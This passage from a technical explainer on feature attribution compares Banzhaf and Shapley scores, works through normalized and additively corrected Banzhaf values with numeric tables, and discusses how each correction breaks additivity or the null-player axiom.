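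The constant must be positive, but the one that restores efficiency may not be. Suppose a game has three features, where {1} and {2} each have worth 2, the full set has worth 1, and all other sets have worth 0. The Banzhaf scores are 1/4, 1/4 and −3/4, which sum to −1/4. Multiplying them by −4 makes them sum to 1, but the scores become −1, −1 and 3, so feature 3 moves from last place to first. This cannot happen on the 0/1 function of a non-constant classifier, because both v(N) and the Banzhaf total are positive there.

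### Comparing scores across instances

A score of 1/2 may be a share of a total or an amount with its own meaning, and shares and amounts can change differently between instances. The table shows the scores of feature 1 in the four-feature classifier on three instances, all with output 1. The scores use the 0/1 function, and the share is the Banzhaf score divided by the Banzhaf total.

| Instance | Banzhaf total | Banzhaf score | Banzhaf share | Shapley score |
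|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,1) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 5/4 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 7/12 |

Feature 1's chance of being critical rises from 1/2 to 5/8 between the second and third instances, because features 3 and 4 provide a second way to complete a sufficient set. Its share of the total stays at 1/2 because the total rises by the same factor, so dividing each instance's scores by their total hides the change. This kind of loss led Einy and Haimanko to question normalization.

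Reporting γ alongside the original scores fully solves the problem here, because readers can then calculate the shares themselves, whereas they can't recover the original scores from the shares alone.

Efficient scores can be read directly as shares only if the total is constant, as it is for the Shapley value on the 0/1 function. SHAP is also efficient, but its total varies with the prediction. A SHAP score of 0.1 is half the total if the prediction is 0.2 above average, and a tenth if it is 1 above average. The score represents the same amount of output in both cases, so a reader who wants to compare shares also needs the totals.

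### Finding features that play no role

Every semivalue satisfies the null-player axiom, so it gives a score of zero to a null feature, one that plays no role, whatever the scores sum to. Reporting γ does not help to find such features. A feature can also score zero without being null, with or without efficiency. In the earlier three-feature game, all the Shapley scores are zero although none of the features is null.

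Whether a feature is null also depends on the characteristic function. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model X1 + X2, where all the features are standard normal and a third feature, X3, has correlation ρ with X1 but is not in the model. They define the worth of a set as the proportion of the output's variance that its features account for. X3 is not null in this game, because knowing X3 helps to predict X1.

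With ρ = 0.8, the Shapley scores are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16. They sum to 1, the full variance, but X3 receives some of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. The Banzhaf scores are the same because only pairs interact. Leave-one-out gives 0.18, 0.5 and 0, so X3 receives no credit, but the scores sum to only 0.68. Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer proportional marginal effects, a rule that Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 1 with no credit for X3.

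The Shapley value and proportional marginal effects are both efficient, but only proportional marginal effects detect unused features. Detecting unused features is therefore not an argument for or against efficiency. Hiraki and colleagues found other proportional rules unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. That cannot happen with proportional marginal effects, because adding features to a set never lowers the proportion of variance it accounts for.

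### Dividing the scores by their total

Multiplying every Banzhaf score by the same number, or adding the same number to every score, can make the scores efficient. For the 0/1 function of the four-feature classifier at (1,1,1,1), the Banzhaf scores sum to 5/4 instead of 1. The first correction divides each score by 5/4, and the second subtracts 1/16 from each of the four scores.

| Feature | Banzhaf | Divided by 5/4 | Reduced by 1/16 | Shapley |
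|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 7/12 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/10 | 5/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| Total | 5/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the Banzhaf scores by a common factor preserves their ratios, and subtracting a common amount from each preserves their differences. Neither correction produces the Shapley scores, so by the uniqueness theorem each must break additivity, symmetry or the null-player axiom.

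*The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value*, by Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro, credits both the additive and the multiplicative correction to a 1992 paper by Hammer and Holzman. *Individual weighted excess and least square values* credits the additive correction to Hammer and Holzman but the multiplicative one to Dubey and Shapley.

Game theorists call the result of the division the normalized Banzhaf value. Van der Laan and van den Brink (1998) point out in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value* that it does not satisfy some of the axioms behind the Banzhaf value. They characterize it with new axioms, and the Shapley value with similar ones. Their motive was to distribute v(N) among the players. *Core Concepts for Share Vectors* (van den Brink and van der Laan, 1999) explains that the Banzhaf value is not adequate for this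 because it is not efficient.

On the 0/1 function, a feature's normalized score is the probability that a randomly chosen swing involves that feature. For feature 1, this is 1/2 of the example's ten swings. But normalizing the scores breaks 2-efficiency, the property that distinguished the Banzhaf value. Merging features 2 and 3 gives a feature with a normalized score of 1/2, while their separate normalized scores sum to 2/5.

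Division also breaks additivity. The games u_{1,2} and u_{1,3,4} show how:

| Feature | u_{1,2}, normalized | u_{1,3,4}, normalized | Sum of the two | u_{1,2} + u_{1,3,4}, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/7 |

The last two columns both sum to 2, but their entries differ. The Banzhaf totals are 1 and 3/4, so the separate games need scaling factors of 1 and 4/3, while the combined game needs 8/7. Someone explaining a model made of many trees therefore could not get the model's normalized scores by normalizing each tree's scores and adding them.

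Knowing γ solves this problem. Van den Brink and van der Laan work with shares, which always sum to 1, and replace additivity with a weighted version. If γ(v) is the total of the original scores in game v, then

γ(v + w) × (share in v + w) = γ(v) × (share in v) + γ(w) × (share in w).

In the example, feature 1 has a share of 1/2 in the first game, where γ is 1, and a share of 1/3 in the second, where γ is 3/4. Its share in the combined game is therefore (1/2 + 1/4) / (7/4) = 3/7, and multiplying by v(N) = 2 gives the 6/7 in the table.

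The choice of weights determines the shares. Van den Brink and van der Laan take a theorem on this from van der Laan and van den Brink (1998), *Axiomatization of a class of share functions for n-person games*. If γ is positive, additive and symmetric on a suitable class of games, then exactly one way of assigning shares satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and weighted additivity. The result is the Shapley shares when γ = v(N) and the Banzhaf shares when γ is the Banzhaf total.

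Shares are undefined when the total is zero. For example, the earlier model M(x1 − x2) with M = 2 has Banzhaf scores of 1 and −1 at (1,1). They already sum to the required total of 0, but the normalization formula divides zero by zero. One could leave these scores unchanged.

Rescaling cannot always make the scores add up to the prediction. Suppose a game has three features, and a set is worth 1 if it contains an odd number of them and 0 otherwise. Every Banzhaf score is then 0 while v(N) is 1, so no factor can restore efficiency. The additive correction works and gives each feature 1/3, which is also its Shapley value.

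### Adding the same amount to every score

The additive correction for n features is

Bᵢ + [ v(N) − Σⱼ Bⱼ ] / n,

where Bᵢ is the Banzhaf score of feature i and v(∅) = 0. It is always defined, and it preserves additivity and symmetry, because both v(N) and the Banzhaf total are additive and every feature receives the same adjustment. It must therefore break the null-player axiom.

If we add a fifth feature that the four-feature classifier ignores, the adjustment to each score becomes −1/20. The scores are then 23/40, 13/40, 3/40, 3/40 and −1/20, so the ignored feature appears to count against the prediction. The other scores change too, although the classifier behaves as before. With 96 ignored features instead of one, each would score −1/400, and together they would account for 0.24 of the 0.25 that must be subtracted from the total.

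The adjustment can also be positive. At the instance (1,0,1,1), the only minimal sufficient set is {1,3,4}, and the Banzhaf scores are 1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/4. The adjustment adds 1/16 to each, so feature 2 scores 1/16 even though it is null. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues give the same game as a voting example. They print 0.1875 for the null player, but the correct value is 0.0625, because with 0.1875 the scores would sum to more than 1.

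Sharing the adjustment only among non-null features would restore the null features' scores to zero. But the number of non-null features varies from game to game, so this version breaks additivity.

Subtracting the same amount from every score preserves their order from highest to lowest, but it can also change their order by absolute size, which people often use when scores have different signs. For example, subtracting 0.1 from scores of 0.3 and −0.2 gives 0.2 and −0.3, so the second feature now has the larger magnitude. Dividing every score by the same non-zero number preserves the order by absolute size.

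Despite these faults, the additive correction has a rationale beyond meeting the total. In *The Least Square Prenucleolus and the Least Square Nucleolus*, Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo define the excess of a set as its worth minus the sum of its members' scores. Among efficient scores, they choose those that minimize the squared deviations of the excesses from their average. According to Alonso-Meijide and colleagues, Ruiz and colleagues proved in 1996 that this solution, the least square prenucleolus, equals the additively corrected Banzhaf value.

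For efficient scores, the average excess is always the same, so minimizing the squared deviations also minimizes the sum of squared excesses. In the four-feature classifier at (1,1,1,1), that sum is 1.81 for the subtracted scores, 1.83 for the Shapley scores and 1.84 for the divided scores. By this measure, the subtracted scores therefore give the best additive approximation to the 0/1 function, by a small margin.

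The measure gives all sets equal weight, whatever their size. In *The family of least square values for transferable utility games*, Valenciano, Sánchez Ruiz and Zarzuelo (1998) studied a family of such values in which the weights can depend on size. According to *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, M. Keane had already solved the general problem in 1968. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues note that additively correcting any semivalue produces a member of this family. The Shapley value is also a member, since its correction is zero. A good fit therefore supports the subtracted scores only if there is a reason to weight all sets equally.

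*Consistency for the additive efficient normalization of semivalues* characterizes these corrected values without the null-player axiom, using symmetry, covariance and a consistency condition that relates a game to a smaller one. Covariance means that rescaling a game, or adding an additive game to it, changes the scores in the corresponding way.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues also study a truncated correction, which gives each player at least what he is worth alone. When each player alone is worth zero and the additive correction would make a score negative, the truncated correction subtracts the same amount from every Banzhaf score but stops at zero. With the fifth, ignored feature included, the scores are 9/16, 5/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 0, so the null feature keeps its score of zero. Truncation does not help at (1,0,1,1), where the adjustment is positive and feature 2 still receives 1/16.

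Truncation can also give zero to features that matter. In a five-player example that Alonso-Meijide and colleagues take from Ruiz and colleagues, v(N) is 2 and the Banzhaf scores are about 0.04, 0.09, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.66. Truncation changes these scores to about 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.57. But neither of the first two players is null. For instance, the second raises the worth of players 3 and 4 from 1 to 1.4 by joining them.
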